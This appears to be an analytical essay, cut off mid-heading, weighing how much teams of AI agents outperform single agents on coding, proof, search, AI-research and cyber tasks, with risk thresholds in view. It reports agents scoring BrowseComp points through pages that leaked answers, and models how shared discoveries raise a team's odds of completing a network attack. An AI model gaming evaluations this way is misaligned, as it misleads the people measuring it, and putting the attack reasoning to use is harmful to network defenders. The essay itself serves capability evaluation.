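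In the last experiment, agents running GPT-5.6-sol had 96 hours to write the smallest program they could that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. The best of four independent agents reached 3,160 bytes, while a team of four reached 1,957. The best known human solution is 2,461 bytes. The team was behind for about the first hour. Later, one of its agents combined a version that could no longer win on its own with a teammate's design and set a new record.

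### Why the studies disagree

The four studies differ in several ways at once, so no single comparison between them can isolate a cause.

| Study | What stayed equal | Scoring | Main type of team | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Average reasoning tokens for the whole team | No scorer chose among answers | Lead, peers or hybrid | Large gains on one benchmark, large losses on another |
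| Yang and Shi | A token limit set from the single agent's use | None during the conversation | Lead with two specialists | Worse in 12 of 13 combinations |
| Wang and colleagues | Number of agents and hours for each | Available during most tasks | Flat teams of ten | Better on 10 of 12 tasks |
| Park and colleagues | Moves or hours for each agent | Levels completed, or a scorer | Flat teams of three to five | Better on games, packing and compression |

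The budget for each agent probably matters most, because the result reversed when Park and colleagues changed it while keeping the game, the model and the type of team the same. When each of five agents had the normal number of moves, the team beat both five independent agents and one agent with five times the moves. When the five had to share one agent's normal number of moves, the team did worse than the single agent on both games, and on LP85 it never got past the first level.

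In the ARC-AGI-3 games, independent agents stayed ahead until each had written about 400,000 tokens. Each team that Kim and colleagues studied had about 4,800 reasoning tokens in total, and Yang and Shi's teams had limits of 17,000 to 300,000. Their tasks were much shorter than the games, so the figures are not directly comparable. But with such small budgets, a team may have to stop before the benefits of sharing have made up for the tokens spent on getting organised. Someone who can afford to run ten agents for 12 hours each is in the situation that Wang and colleagues studied, and the losses reported by Kim and colleagues are weak evidence of what that person could achieve.

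Being able to check progress also seems important. If a program can score a solution, an agent can ignore a teammate's bad idea and copy a good one. Without a score, the agents have to judge one another's arguments and may accept a mistake that is argued confidently. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of command-line tasks where feedback may not show which of two unfinished solutions is better. Park and colleagues found that a pair of communicating agents did better on it than one attempt but no better than two separate attempts. Two of the tasks Wang and colleagues used also gave no official score until the end. Teams gained 9% on one and lost 2% on the other, both below the median of 13%, though two tasks are too few to show a pattern.

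Scoring may also explain why the studies reached different conclusions about lead agents. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a lead agent helped because it was the only check on the workers' results. Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a lead agent on three tasks that had a scorer, and these teams did worse than both flat teams and independent agents at every budget. On the groundwater task, the best of ten teams with a lead scored 68.4, while flat teams averaged 76.5. The scorer already checked the results, so the lead mostly added delay. Workers had to wait for its instructions and could learn of one another's discoveries only through it.

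However, the task affects the results more than the type of team does. Kim and colleagues found that all three kinds of communicating team gained 73% to 81% over a single agent on financial analysis, but did much worse than a single agent on planning. An agent in the Minecraft planning benchmark can look up a recipe in one step, so a teammate has nothing useful to report. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent may need many moves to find out what a button does, so learning the answer from a teammate can save moves for the next problem.

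Difficulty matters too, but not simply as a limit at 45%. When Wang and colleagues repeated eight tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams won clearly on only two and narrowly on a third, partly because a single agent could already do some of the tasks easily. On the mathematics task, which had produced the small model's largest gain, independent agents scored about a point higher than teams.

Teams can also fail to help because a task is too hard. On one of the kernel tasks, almost every attempt by the small model scored zero, and 100 independent agents did slightly better than ten teams, because teammates had few successes to share. The largest gains came on tasks of intermediate difficulty, where a single agent seldom finished but often made some progress. On the mathematics task, an agent averaged 3.5 points out of 100, and teammates could build on each proof it completed. A developer therefore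 can't tell from a single agent's success rate of zero whether a team would succeed. It would help to know how far the failed attempts got and whether they all got stuck in the same place.

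## Coding tasks: what teams add

A program can pass most of its tests and still fail some, so coding tasks show how far an unsuccessful attempt got. In the benchmark ProgramBench, an agent receives a finished program and its documentation, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The agent can run the original but cannot see its code, may not decompile it, and has no internet access. Hidden tests then check how closely the copy matches the original. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg.

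In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, researchers at the AI company Cohere gave these tasks to single agents and to teams. They used three OpenAI models of increasing ability and price: GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol. In each team, a lead agent decided how many workers to start, up to five, and gave each an assignment. The workers never saw the full task. The work had three stages: planning (mostly running the original program to find out what it does), writing the code and checking it. Some leads delegated all three stages, while others delegated only one and did the rest themselves. Single agents received the same three-stage instructions.

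The table gives average scores out of 100 over three runs, with the cost per task in brackets. In these teams, the lead could keep working while its workers ran.

| Model | One agent | Team, planning delegated | Team, all stages delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 37.4 ($0.01) | 42.5 ($0.04) | 40.2 ($0.07) |
| Terra | 47.1 ($0.16) | 51.5 ($0.42) | 54.5 ($1.08) |
| Sol | 57.7 ($0.38) | 63.6 ($1.24) | 63.2 ($2.55) |

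The Sol teams cost between three and seven times as much as one Sol agent. For Sol, delegating only the planning worked as well as delegating everything and cost half as much. Terra, however, scored three points higher when the lead delegated every stage.

None of these teams matched the next model's solo score. The planning team closed about half the gap between Luna's and Terra's solo scores, and full delegation closed about 70% of the gap between Terra's and Sol's. If this test measured a dangerous ability and the risk threshold were 50 points, Terra would be below the threshold alone and above it in either team. A safety margin of eight points would have covered every gain in the table.

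### Extra work or teamwork?

The Cohere researchers didn't match budgets or compare teams with the best of several separate attempts, but their data allow a rough estimate. The better of two scores *a* and *b* is their average plus half the gap between them:

max(*a*, *b*) = (*a* + *b*)/2 + |*a* − *b*|/2

A planning team whose lead waited for its workers scored 63.4 and cost $1.12. Three runs by a single Sol agent cost $1.14, and the best of the three would average nearly 63 if scores spread evenly above and below their average. The difference is less than a point and could be due to chance. The estimate for three runs is based on the single agent's average score of 57.7 and the average difference of 6.6 points between two of its runs on the same task. The better of two runs would average 3.3 points above 57.7, or 61.0, and the best of three would average about 5 points above it.

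This estimate assumes that someone can pick the best of the three programs without seeing the hidden tests. An agent could compare each one with the original on many inputs, but it would sometimes choose wrongly. Even so, spending the same money on repeated attempts would probably produce most of the Sol team's gain.

Better instructions also raised a single agent's score about as much as using a team did. Without the three-stage instructions, one Sol agent scored 52.1 for $0.24. The instructions added 5.6 points for another $0.14, and switching to a planning team then added 5.9 points for another $0.86. A developer that tested a single Sol agent without the instructions would need a margin of 12 points to cover both gains.

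The teams were also slower. A single Sol agent finished in 2.5 minutes on average, while the planning team took 5.1 minutes and the team that delegated everything took 7.6. These teams wrote better programs but took longer, which is the opposite of what the speed view predicts. Gains were larger on easy tasks, except for teams that delegated only the coding, which generally did worst on those tasks.

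### Which work to delegate

Planning probably benefited most because agents in ProgramBench have to work out what the program does. Several workers can each investigate a different feature, and the lead can use everything they find. A weak model can investigate a feature well enough to be useful. When a Sol lead delegated planning to Luna workers, the team scored 60.5 for $0.50. It gained 2.8 points for an additional $0.12, while the all-Sol planning team gained 5.9 points for an additional $0.86.

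A team that delegated the coding to Luna scored 56.3, below a Sol agent working alone, and cost more. When Luna workers did only the checking, the score hardly changed. A Terra lead with Luna planners scored 51.6, about the same as with Terra planners but six points below a single Sol agent. In these experiments, the lead's ability largely determined how well a team could do.

The Cohere researchers also tested teams with a fixed number of Luna workers (2, 4, 8 or 16) under a Sol lead. The score kept rising as planners were added, reaching about 62 with 16. Those 16 planners ran the original program 109 times in total, compared with 15 times for two planners. Adding coders or checkers stopped helping after four. With 16 coders, each assignment was less than a third as long as with two, and the weaker model made 85% of the edits instead of 54%. In its final check, the lead ran the original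 program five or six times whether it had two modules to combine or 16.

The Cohere researchers emphasise that the team with 16 planners came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team at 70% lower cost. That all-Sol team delegated every stage, which was the more expensive way to use Sol. Compared with the all-Sol planning team, the 16-planner team cost about 40% less and scored about two points lower. The researchers ran each of these fixed team sizes only once.

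The best stage to delegate depends on what the task leaves unknown. The Cohere researchers tried a second benchmark, Commit0-Lite, in which agents rebuild software libraries, given the file layout, an outline of every function and the tests. With little left to discover, delegating the coding was the best single-stage choice in eight of ten settings. The evidence is weak because the benchmark has only 16 tasks and Sol could already solve 12 of them perfectly.

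Workers in most of these teams couldn't talk to one another. When the researchers added a messaging tool, workers sent most of their messages to the lead and fewer than one per task to each other. A common question was where to find the original program after a worker had overwritten it with its own version. Messaging didn't improve the scores of Sol teams, and it lowered those of all-Luna teams by four to seven points. About half of Luna's attempts to send a message failed, often because it addressed an agent that didn't exist. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about flat teams like those of Wang and colleagues, whose agents regularly built on what others had posted.

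### The same benchmark with more effort

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports a different result on ProgramBench. A team of three agents reached a score of 60 about 1.8 times as fast as one agent but used more tokens. The scores later levelled off and converged, so the team saved time but did not produce a noticeably better program. A 1.8-fold speedup from three agents corresponds to λ = log 1.8/log 3 ≈ 0.54, which is within the range that Ord estimated.

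The two teams of agents worked differently. Anthropic's three agents all saw the whole task, could message one another and shared code, though one coordinated the work and submitted the result. Anthropic calculated its times from token counts and the time spent running tools, whereas the Cohere researchers used recorded times. But the most likely reason for the different results is how much work the single agent did before it stopped. Anthropic ran every agent at maximum effort with a limit of a million tokens. The Cohere researchers used medium effort, and their Sol agent finished after about 22 tool calls. An agent that stops so early leaves many features of the original program untested, so extra agents can easily find something to add.

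The Cohere researchers also tried Opus 4.8 at medium effort on a sample of 30 tasks. Its team scored 5.9 points more than a single agent, at 2.3 times the cost. At maximum effort, a team using the same model scored level with a single agent. Effort may not fully explain this difference, because the type of team also differed and 30 tasks is a small sample.

Effort can affect scores more than teamwork does. A single agent using the older Claude Opus 4.7 scored 51 in the Cohere experiments and between 71 and 84 in Anthropic's. Anthropic left out 34 tasks on which the original program scored below 90 on the hidden tests, but this can't explain the whole difference. Even if Opus 4.7 had scored zero on all 34 in the Cohere runs, its average on the other 166 would have been only 51 × 200/166 ≈ 61. If the two scores are otherwise comparable, more effort and a different scaffold added at least ten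 points, more than any team gain in the table.

The scores in Anthropic's team test converged even though the benchmark left room for higher ones. In the company's single-agent tests, Opus 4.8 scored 79 with one allowance of up to a million tokens and 88 with five such allowances. Giving one agent more tokens may therefore be a good way to get the best possible copy of a program.

Some models also rarely delegate unless instructed to. In the Cohere experiments, a lead agent running Opus 4.7 with only brief instructions started an average of 0.3 workers per task, and the team scored the same as a single agent. With instructions to delegate at every stage, the team gained four to six points. Claude Haiku 4.5 delegated readily but gained nothing, at about twice the cost. A developer that reports no benefit from a team should therefore also report how often the agents delegated.

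### Eighty agents building one game

A ProgramBench task is small enough for one lead agent to keep track of the whole program. Larger projects have more parts that depend on one another, and agents change those parts while other agents are still using them. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which groups of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group shared a forum and a code repository.

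Anthropic had groups of agents build games, using five of its models and three kinds of organisation. It told some groups to form their own teams, gave others a list of teams to form, such as core programming and play testing, and in the remaining groups put one agent in charge as chief executive. The organisation made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace that didn't suit human players.

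The models differed much more in how they combined their work. In a shared project, an agent proposes a change as a pull request, which becomes part of the main program only when someone merges it. Groups of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but merged few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The share they merged fell steeply as groups grew from 10 agents to 80. Newer models merged most of their pull requests.

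Anthropic also measured how much code the agents shared. For each file an agent worked on, Anthropic calculated the proportion that other agents had written. It averaged these proportions into a score for the agent, giving more weight to files the agent had mostly written itself. For example, if an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, and other agents wrote the rest, its score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A score of zero means the agent worked only on files that no other agent worked on.

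By this measure, Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly because their agents worked apart. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files. Only Sonnet 5's agents worked on the same files and still merged a high share of their changes.

Agents that work in separate files can't change the same line, but their parts may still not fit together. If one agent writes the combat system and another changes how the game stores a character's health, combat may stop working even though no other agent edited its file. In the Cohere teams, coders almost never wrote to the same file, yet using more than four didn't help, because the lead still had to make all the pieces work together. By contrast, when agents search for software flaws, a flaw that one agent misses doesn't spoil what another finds.

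Copies of one model can also get in each other's way by making the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branches (separate lines of work on the code) the same name. The forum could have helped them divide the work, but only if they used it before they began.

Anthropic didn't give the task to a single agent, so its results can't show whether teamwork made the games better or worse. It attributed the games' quality to the models' poor taste in games and need for human direction, which would probably affect a single agent too. A high merge rate shows that the agents could combine their changes, but it is little evidence that the changes were worth making. The agents in ProgramBench could compare their work with the original program, but these agents had no similar way to check whether their game was fun.

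### Carrying on or starting again

The parts of a proof about software depend closely on each other, and the proof can be checked reliably. In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs and proofs that the programs were correct. The proof checker Lean accepted or rejected each result. A single agent wrote a program and a proof, read the error messages and tried again, up to 32 times.

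The team divided the proof into separate claims (for example, that a loop never reads past the end of a list) and gave each claim to its own agents. If an agent judged its claim impossible to prove, it could ask for a change to the program. The system then revised the program, which could change the task for all the other agents, and reused any earlier proofs that still applied.

Gloeckle and colleagues wanted to know how long it remained worthwhile to continue one run instead of starting again. They took GPT-5 and a benchmark called Clever, and compared spending a whole budget on one copy of the system with dividing it equally between two independent copies. Let *p*(*C*) be the chance that one copy solves a problem within *C* calls to the model. One copy is the better choice when:

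*p*(*C*) > 1 − (1 − *p*(*C*/2))²

If one copy solves a problem 30% of the time within 600 calls, at least one of two independent copies will solve it 51% of the time, using up to 1,200 calls in total. Letting a single copy continue to 1,200 calls is better only if it solves the problem more than 51% of the time. Across the benchmark, running two copies became better than running one for longer at about 1,200 calls for the team, but at only about 22 for a single agent.

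A single agent that is still stuck after a few attempts does better to start over, whereas the team can keep using what it has already proved. But the two figures are a little closer than they look, because the team's calls are spread over many claims. With 30 claims to prove, 1,200 calls would be only 40 per claim.

The crossover doesn't show which system solves more problems. The main comparison was between the team and 16 separate agents, which were counted as solving a problem if any of them succeeded. Each separate agent could make up to 32 attempts, for a total of 512. The team could use up to 128 agents with eight attempts each, for a total of 1,024. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on Clever and on another benchmark, Verina.

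| Model | Verina: separate agents | Verina: team | Clever: separate agents | Clever: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.6 | 57.7 | 53.8 | 46.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6 | 57.7 | 32.8 | 34.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63.3 | 51.9 | 59.6 | 41.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.1 | 66.7 | 62.1 | 57.8 |

The team did worse with three of the four models, despite its higher limit. On Clever, where the crossover came at 1,200 calls, GPT-5 solved seven percentage points fewer problems as a team. Sharing proofs made further work on a run more useful, but not by enough to make up for the team's slower start within these budgets. The team might overtake separate agents with a much larger budget, but the comparison did not test one. Separate agents also have an unusual advantage here because Lean checks each attempt, so there is no risk of choosing a wrong one.

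The way agents share their work also affects how well they perform. In an earlier design, all the agents edited one file, and each could change the program, add a supporting proof or rewrite the main proof. Gloeckle and colleagues found that this design did worse than both single agents and the later team, and they dropped it.

Their largest success was a verified version of Heapsort, a standard method for sorting a list. It took 357 agents running Claude 4.5 Opus. Models had failed to write and prove the whole program, so the researchers first divided it by hand into three parts and specified what each should do. They don't report giving the same parts to a single agent, which might also have succeeded once people had done the planning.

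## Research tasks: what teams add

Agents searching for information can divide the task without interfering with each other's work. One agent can look through university websites while another reads old newspapers, and either may find the answer. Proofs and AI experiments are harder to divide, and the evidence on what teams add to them is much weaker.

### Searching the web

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are on the open web but hard to find. Anthropic has published scores on this benchmark for several of its models, working alone and in teams. A single agent could use up to 10 million tokens per question and summarised its own history whenever its context grew too long.

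| Model | One agent | Type of team | Team | Token limit for the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | Lead with workers | 86.6% | 1 million for the lead, no total stated |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | Five agents with the same tools | 85.4% | 5 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | Lead with workers | 88.5% | No overall limit |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | Ten agents with the same tools | 92.2% | 10 million |
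| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | Lead with workers | 93.3% | 1 million per agent, any number of agents |

The best Mythos 5 team answered about 67 more questions than a single agent, which is too large a difference to attribute to chance. The five Opus 4.8 agents answered only about 14 more, which could be due to chance.

Only the ten Mythos 5 agents had the same total token limit as the single agent they were compared with, and they scored 4.2 points higher. Even so, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 teams used more tokens than single agents, and that token use rose with the number of agents. It had earlier found that a single Opus 4.6 agent left part of its limit unused on most questions. An agent stops once it settles on an answer, so a higher limit doesn't help if that answer is wrong. Teams may do better partly because some agents keep working after others have stopped.

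The teams and the single agent therefore did not use equal numbers of tokens in any of these comparisons, but the comparisons make it unlikely that a tight limit held the single agent back. Every Mythos 5 team beat the single agent, including a team of three that could use only 3 million tokens in total.

A fairer test would let several agents search separately and then choose among their answers. Anthropic's comparison on BrowseComp did not include this, but its results on another benchmark, WebArena, suggest that it could matter. WebArena agents carry out tasks on working copies of websites, such as online shops. Opus 4.6 completed 68.0% of the tasks on a single attempt and 74.0% in at least one of five attempts. The best multi-agent system in Anthropic's comparison, built by another developer, scored 74.3%. One agent given five attempts therefore nearly matched the multi-agent system,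 provided someone could tell which attempt had worked. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because many of the leading multi-agent systems use prompts written for particular websites.

Teams gained less on DeepSearchQA, where each of the 900 questions requires a complete list of answers. An Opus 4.6 team scored 92.5% and the best single agent 91.3%, on a measure that penalises missing and wrong answers. The single agent was already finding nearly everything, so a team had little to add, even though collecting a long list seems an ideal job to divide. Anthropic ran each configuration only once, so the 1.2-point difference may be due to chance.

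### A weaker model's team against a stronger model

On BrowseComp, the best Opus 4.8 team scored 88.5% and a single Mythos 5 agent scored 88.0%, effectively a tie. The comparison is reasonably fair because the single-agent tests of the two models used the same token limit and level of effort. For this kind of search, running Opus 4.8 as a team made up for the whole difference between it and a more capable model. None of the Cohere researchers' same-model coding teams did this. However, the Opus 4.8 team had no overall token limit, and one Mythos 5 agent might still do better on a fixed budget.

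Newer models also seem to gain more from working in teams. The best team eliminated 17% of a single agent's wrong answers with Opus 4.6, 27% with Opus 4.8 and 44% with Mythos 5. This comparison is only suggestive, because Anthropic changed the teams' design and token limits between models.

The same pattern appears in Anthropic's coding tests. On ProgramBench, a team of three Opus 4.8 agents finished level with a single agent. With Mythos 5, a team of five finished 7.9 points ahead of a single agent and reached a score of 60% about 3.2 times as fast. But each agent could use a million tokens, so the team had five times the single agent's allowance. A single Opus 4.8 agent had gained nine points from a fivefold increase in its allowance. If Mythos 5 benefits as much, the extra tokens could account for the team's entire lead.

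### Where the time goes

Teams also answered BrowseComp questions faster. By Anthropic's estimates, which leave out delays caused by busy servers, a team of three Mythos 5 agents was 2.2 times as fast as a single agent, and teams of five and ten were both 2.7 times as fast. Anthropic reported a larger saving with Opus 4.8, where five agents took a fifth of the time one agent took.

These averages combine easy and hard questions, on which the results differed greatly. Anthropic counted a question as hard if earlier Claude models had answered it correctly less than half the time. Ten Mythos 5 agents were 1.6 times as fast as one on a typical hard question, but 0.8 times as fast on a typical easy one. Anthropic's explanation is that one agent already answers easy questions quickly, so the time spent coordinating roughly offsets the gain from working in parallel.

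The total time fell much more, by a factor of 2.0 for the easy questions and 4.4 for the hard ones, because a few very long searches make up most of the total. Suppose one agent takes a minute on each of nine questions and an hour on a tenth. If a team takes 75 seconds on each of the nine and 15 minutes on the tenth, it is slower on nine of the ten questions but finishes the whole set 2.6 times as fast.

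The way a lead agent manages its workers affects speed and cost. In one design, the lead sent out a group of workers and waited for all of them to return, so each round took as long as its slowest search. The lead then started new workers for the next round, and these used tokens to relearn what earlier workers had found. In another design, workers kept their context between assignments and the lead kept working while they searched. For any given accuracy, either this second design or a team of equals was faster and cheaper than the first. A developer that tried only the first design would have underestimated what Mythos 5 teams could do.

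The BrowseComp results suggest that teams do more than save time, since the single agent took longer and still scored lower. But the single agent usually stopped on its own with tokens left. To find out whether more time would have let it match the team, Anthropic would have to make it keep checking its answer until it had used as many tokens as the team.

### A strong lead with cheaper searchers

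A team can also combine a strong model with weaker ones. Anthropic tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 on an internal benchmark of difficult searches. The lead agent could not search the web. It divided each question into parts, sent them to workers that could search, and reconciled their sometimes inconsistent reports.

| Lead | Workers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None (Opus 4.5 alone) | None | 74.8% |
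| Opus 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | 87.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | 92.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | 66.5% |

Opus 4.5 scored 12.2 points more with Haiku, the smallest of the three models, as its workers than it did alone. The team therefore beat its best member, whereas Pappu and colleagues' voting groups often failed to benefit from theirs. In the Opus team, the strongest member was in charge and the weaker ones only had to retrieve information.

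The choice of lead mattered more than the choice of workers. Replacing Sonnet with Opus as the lead of a team of Sonnet workers added 18.9 points. Replacing Haiku workers with Opus workers under an Opus lead added 5.3. Haiku workers did 1.6 points better than Sonnet workers, though this difference may be due to chance. The lead's ability also mattered most in the Cohere researchers' coding teams.

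Anthropic doesn't report token budgets for this test, so some or all of the 12 points could come from the extra searching. Some could also come from dividing the material among several contexts. When one agent reads dozens of web pages, old results fill its context, whereas a lead agent sees only its workers' reports.

A single agent can get some of the same benefit from memory tools. On BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the benchmark with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, Anthropic let Opus 4.5 store notes outside its context and start again with an empty one. Its score rose from 67.6% to 72.9%, about as large a gain as the best Mythos 5 team made on BrowseComp. An experimenter would have to give the single agent these memory tools and as many tokens as the team used before crediting the 12 points to teamwork.

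Testing a model by itself can still understate what users can achieve with it. Opus 4.5 scored 74.8% alone, but a user could have reached 87.0% by adding copies of a cheaper Anthropic model. Anthropic could test this combination before release because it owned both models.

### Answers found by unintended means

A correct answer on the BrowseComp benchmark isn't always evidence of skill at searching, because an agent may come across a page that gives away the answer. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected its Opus 4.6 scores after improving the software it used to detect such cases. The improved software flagged 11 of the team's answers (0.87% of the 1,266 questions) and three of the single agent's (0.24%).

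Teams appear to do this more often, but these counts are too small to confirm it. If each of the 14 flagged answers had been equally likely to come from either system, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. The counts may also not be comparable, because Anthropic describes the single agent's three cases as ones its original software had missed but does not say this of the team's 11. A team that opens more pages also has more chances to come across a leaked answer, so its rate per page could be the same as a single agent's.

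Anthropic corrected the two scores differently. It blocked the pages that had leaked answers and reran the team on its 11 questions, and the team got eight right. It marked the single agent's three answers wrong without rerunning it. Each system therefore lost three correct answers, and the team's lead stayed at 2.8 points.

The team would still lead by 2.0 points if all 11 of its unintended answers were marked wrong and the single agent kept all three of its own. The team would then score 85.9% and the single agent 84.0%. Unintended answers of the kind Anthropic detected could therefore explain at most about 0.9 points of the original difference. They matter more when a team's advantage is small, such as the 1.1 points that five Opus 4.8 agents gained.

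### The Navier–Stokes run

The most famous result attributed to a team of agents is the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI announced in September 2026. According to Naam, about 10,000 agents worked in parallel during an 88-hour run. He and Understanding AI both rely on OpenAI's announcement, so the result is best treated as the company's claim. Even a correct proof wouldn't show that 10,000 agents were necessary to find it.

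The run used 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of work by one agent. Understanding AI suggests that a single agent might have found the proof eventually, and that the swarm mainly allowed OpenAI to find it sooner. If so, and if Ord's range for how well agents share work applies here, one agent would have needed between one and just over six years. A team of 1,000 would have needed about 12 to 18 days, compared with less than four for the actual run. This calculation assumes that one agent would eventually find the proof, but nobody knows whether it would.

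Brown said that OpenAI had not tried 1,000 agents because running thousands of them is expensive. A run of 1,000 agents over the same 88 hours should cost roughly a tenth as much as the original. But a single run could succeed or fail by luck, so a useful comparison would need several runs.

Brown's view that teamwork deserves less than 10% of the credit is also hard to interpret, because credit doesn't divide neatly between two things that are both necessary. If an older model would have failed even with 10,000 agents, and the new model would have failed with only one, then OpenAI needed both the better model and the team to get the proof. Brown's remark implies that the new model mattered far more than the number of agents, but we can't infer from it whether the model could have found the proof alone, which a developer would need to know if the task were dangerous.

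To isolate the effect of communication, OpenAI would have to compare the team with 10,000 agents that couldn't exchange messages, not with a smaller team.

Smaller experiments in mathematics don't settle how much communication would have mattered. On Wang and colleagues' formal-proof task, working in teams nearly tripled a small model's score but didn't help a stronger one. That fits Brown's emphasis on the model, but the stronger model was already doing well alone, so the result may not carry over to unsolved problems, where every attempt so far has failed.

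### AI research

Of all kinds of research, AI research bears most directly on risk thresholds, but the evidence about teams is even more indirect. Naam cites OpenAI figures of 124 times the tokens per researcher for 1.6 times the experiments, but these don't count agents, so they can't show how well agents work together. A researcher who once used AI to fix an occasional bug and now has it write all the code would use far more tokens without ever running a team of agents.

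The number of experiments is also a poor measure of what research achieves. A good team might compare results, notice that two planned experiments would answer the same question, and run only one. This would save time and computing power, but the team would look less productive by Naam's measure. If OpenAI's researchers now run 1.6 times as many experiments and each is twice as likely to lead to an improvement, they make 3.2 times as many improvements. The figures don't show whether experiments have become more likely to lead to improvements.

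Both figures are per researcher, so researchers' time may also be a limit. Naam notes that OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their coding scores had led him to expect. If each researcher has time to plan and interpret only so many experiments, adding agents will use more tokens without adding many experiments, even if the agents cooperate perfectly.

A fair comparison between a team and agents working separately would therefore have to give both the same amount of human help and the same chips for experiments. It should measure how much improvement each group finds rather than how many experiments it runs.

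Measures of a whole company's pace of progress are closer to what matters for a threshold, but they don't isolate the effect of teamwork either. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its development. It also judged Claude Opus 5.5 to be far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers. These findings suggest that teams of agents had not yet transformed the company's research.

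Teams of agents that only save time on AI research could still lead to more capable models. Understanding AI points out that agents don't become smarter by running experiments, but their findings may make the next model smarter. If teams made research three times as fast, which Brown did not rule out, a year's progress would take four months. A model expected to reach a dangerous level in a year might then reach it eight months early, even if no team had done anything that one agent couldn't eventually do.

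## Cyber tasks: what teams add

Agents looking for security flaws can divide a program among themselves, much as they divide up a web search. Breaking into a network is harder to divide because each step depends on the access gained in the one before. The best measurements of teams cover the search for flaws, while the most dramatic evidence comes from a real attack rather than an experiment.

### Forty-five agents looking for flaws

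In its August 2026 comparison, Anthropic gave each of 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview the same prompt, a separate virtual machine and access to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and another agent decided whether each flaw they submitted was new and valid. Anthropic compared them with independent agents that ran the same model, but each of these was assigned a section of code to search.

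| | Team of 45 | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Where they searched | Anywhere in 15 projects | Core directories only |
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

The raw rates are misleading because about half of the flaws the team found were outside the core directories. Counting only the 133 or so inside them, the team found 4.9 flaws per million tokens. That rate is still 50% higher than the independent agents' rate, but Anthropic calls the two methods comparable in those directories. The independent agents found only 21 flaws, so the difference could be due to chance.

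This narrower comparison is still slightly unfair to both sides. It counts all 27 million tokens against the team, including those it spent outside the core directories. But the team could also skip parts of the core that looked unpromising, while the independent agents had to search the sections they were given. To isolate the effect of the forum, Anthropic would have to let the independent agents search wherever they liked.

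Without a forum, free agents might all search the same places, but a forum doesn't guarantee that agents will divide the work well. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents that could talk to one another had to build something impressive, and more than half still chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images by simulating light) or a compiler that could compile itself.

The team found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, with 12 on both lists. Anthropic concludes that the methods are largely complementary, but the small overlap is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the independent agents found few flaws and the team found more than half of them. The nine it missed would raise the team's total by about 3%, to 275.

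The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many flaws the core directories contained, using the method biologists use to count fish in a lake. The team found 12 of the 21 flaws on the independent list, or 57%. If it found the same share of all the flaws that either method could detect, its 133 core flaws imply a total of 133/0.57 ≈ 233. The true total is probably higher, because two groups running the same model tend to find the same easy flaws, which makes the 57% too high. The team was also still finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate, so it was not close to running out.

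A team running Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws, less than a sixth as many as the Mythos Preview team. If the two teams used similar numbers of tokens, changing the model made a bigger difference than the entire threefold gap in raw rates between the team and the independent agents.

Anthropic nevertheless predicts that specialisation and coordination will eventually outperform uncoordinated search. The agents in its team built their own tools and learned to specialise in particular types of flaw. This is a plausible reason for teams to improve, especially on long runs, where an agent has time to use a tool it has built. But the experiment didn't measure how many flaws the team found because of specialisation, so the prediction rests mainly on observations of how the agents behaved.

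### From finding flaws to using them

Anderson accepts that the team and the independent agents found similar numbers of flaws per token, but argues that coordination helps more in real attacks. An agent can find a flaw in a single file without help, but an attacker usually has to combine several weaknesses, and the agent that finds one may not be the agent that can use it.

Sharing discoveries could make a team of agents much more likely to complete an attack than the same agents working separately. Suppose an attack requires three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 30% chance of making each one. A single agent makes all three 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If ten agents work separately, at least one of them completes the attack about 24% of the time (1 − 0.973¹⁰). If they share their discoveries, the three can come from different agents. At least one of the ten makes a given discovery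 about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰), so the team makes all three and completes the attack about 92% of the time.

If the attack required only one discovery, ten separate agents would succeed 97% of the time and sharing would add nothing. That may be why the forum made so little difference to the search for flaws.

The calculation assumes that an agent can pass on a discovery in a message and that agents fail independently. If every copy of the model gets stuck at the same step, sharing what they have learned about the other steps won't help. A single agent would also succeed 92% of the time if it had time to try each discovery ten times and remembered what it had already found, but it could take ten times as long. In an attack on a defended network, the extra time gives the defenders a chance to respond, so a team that only saves time might still succeed where a single agent would fail.

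Agents can sometimes benefit from one another's work without a forum. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an evaluation in which one model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left in the target system. This is a single observation of one agent following another, not a test of teamwork. But it suggests that an agent can benefit from another's partial progress in an attack, even when the two run different models.

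### A controlled comparison on small targets

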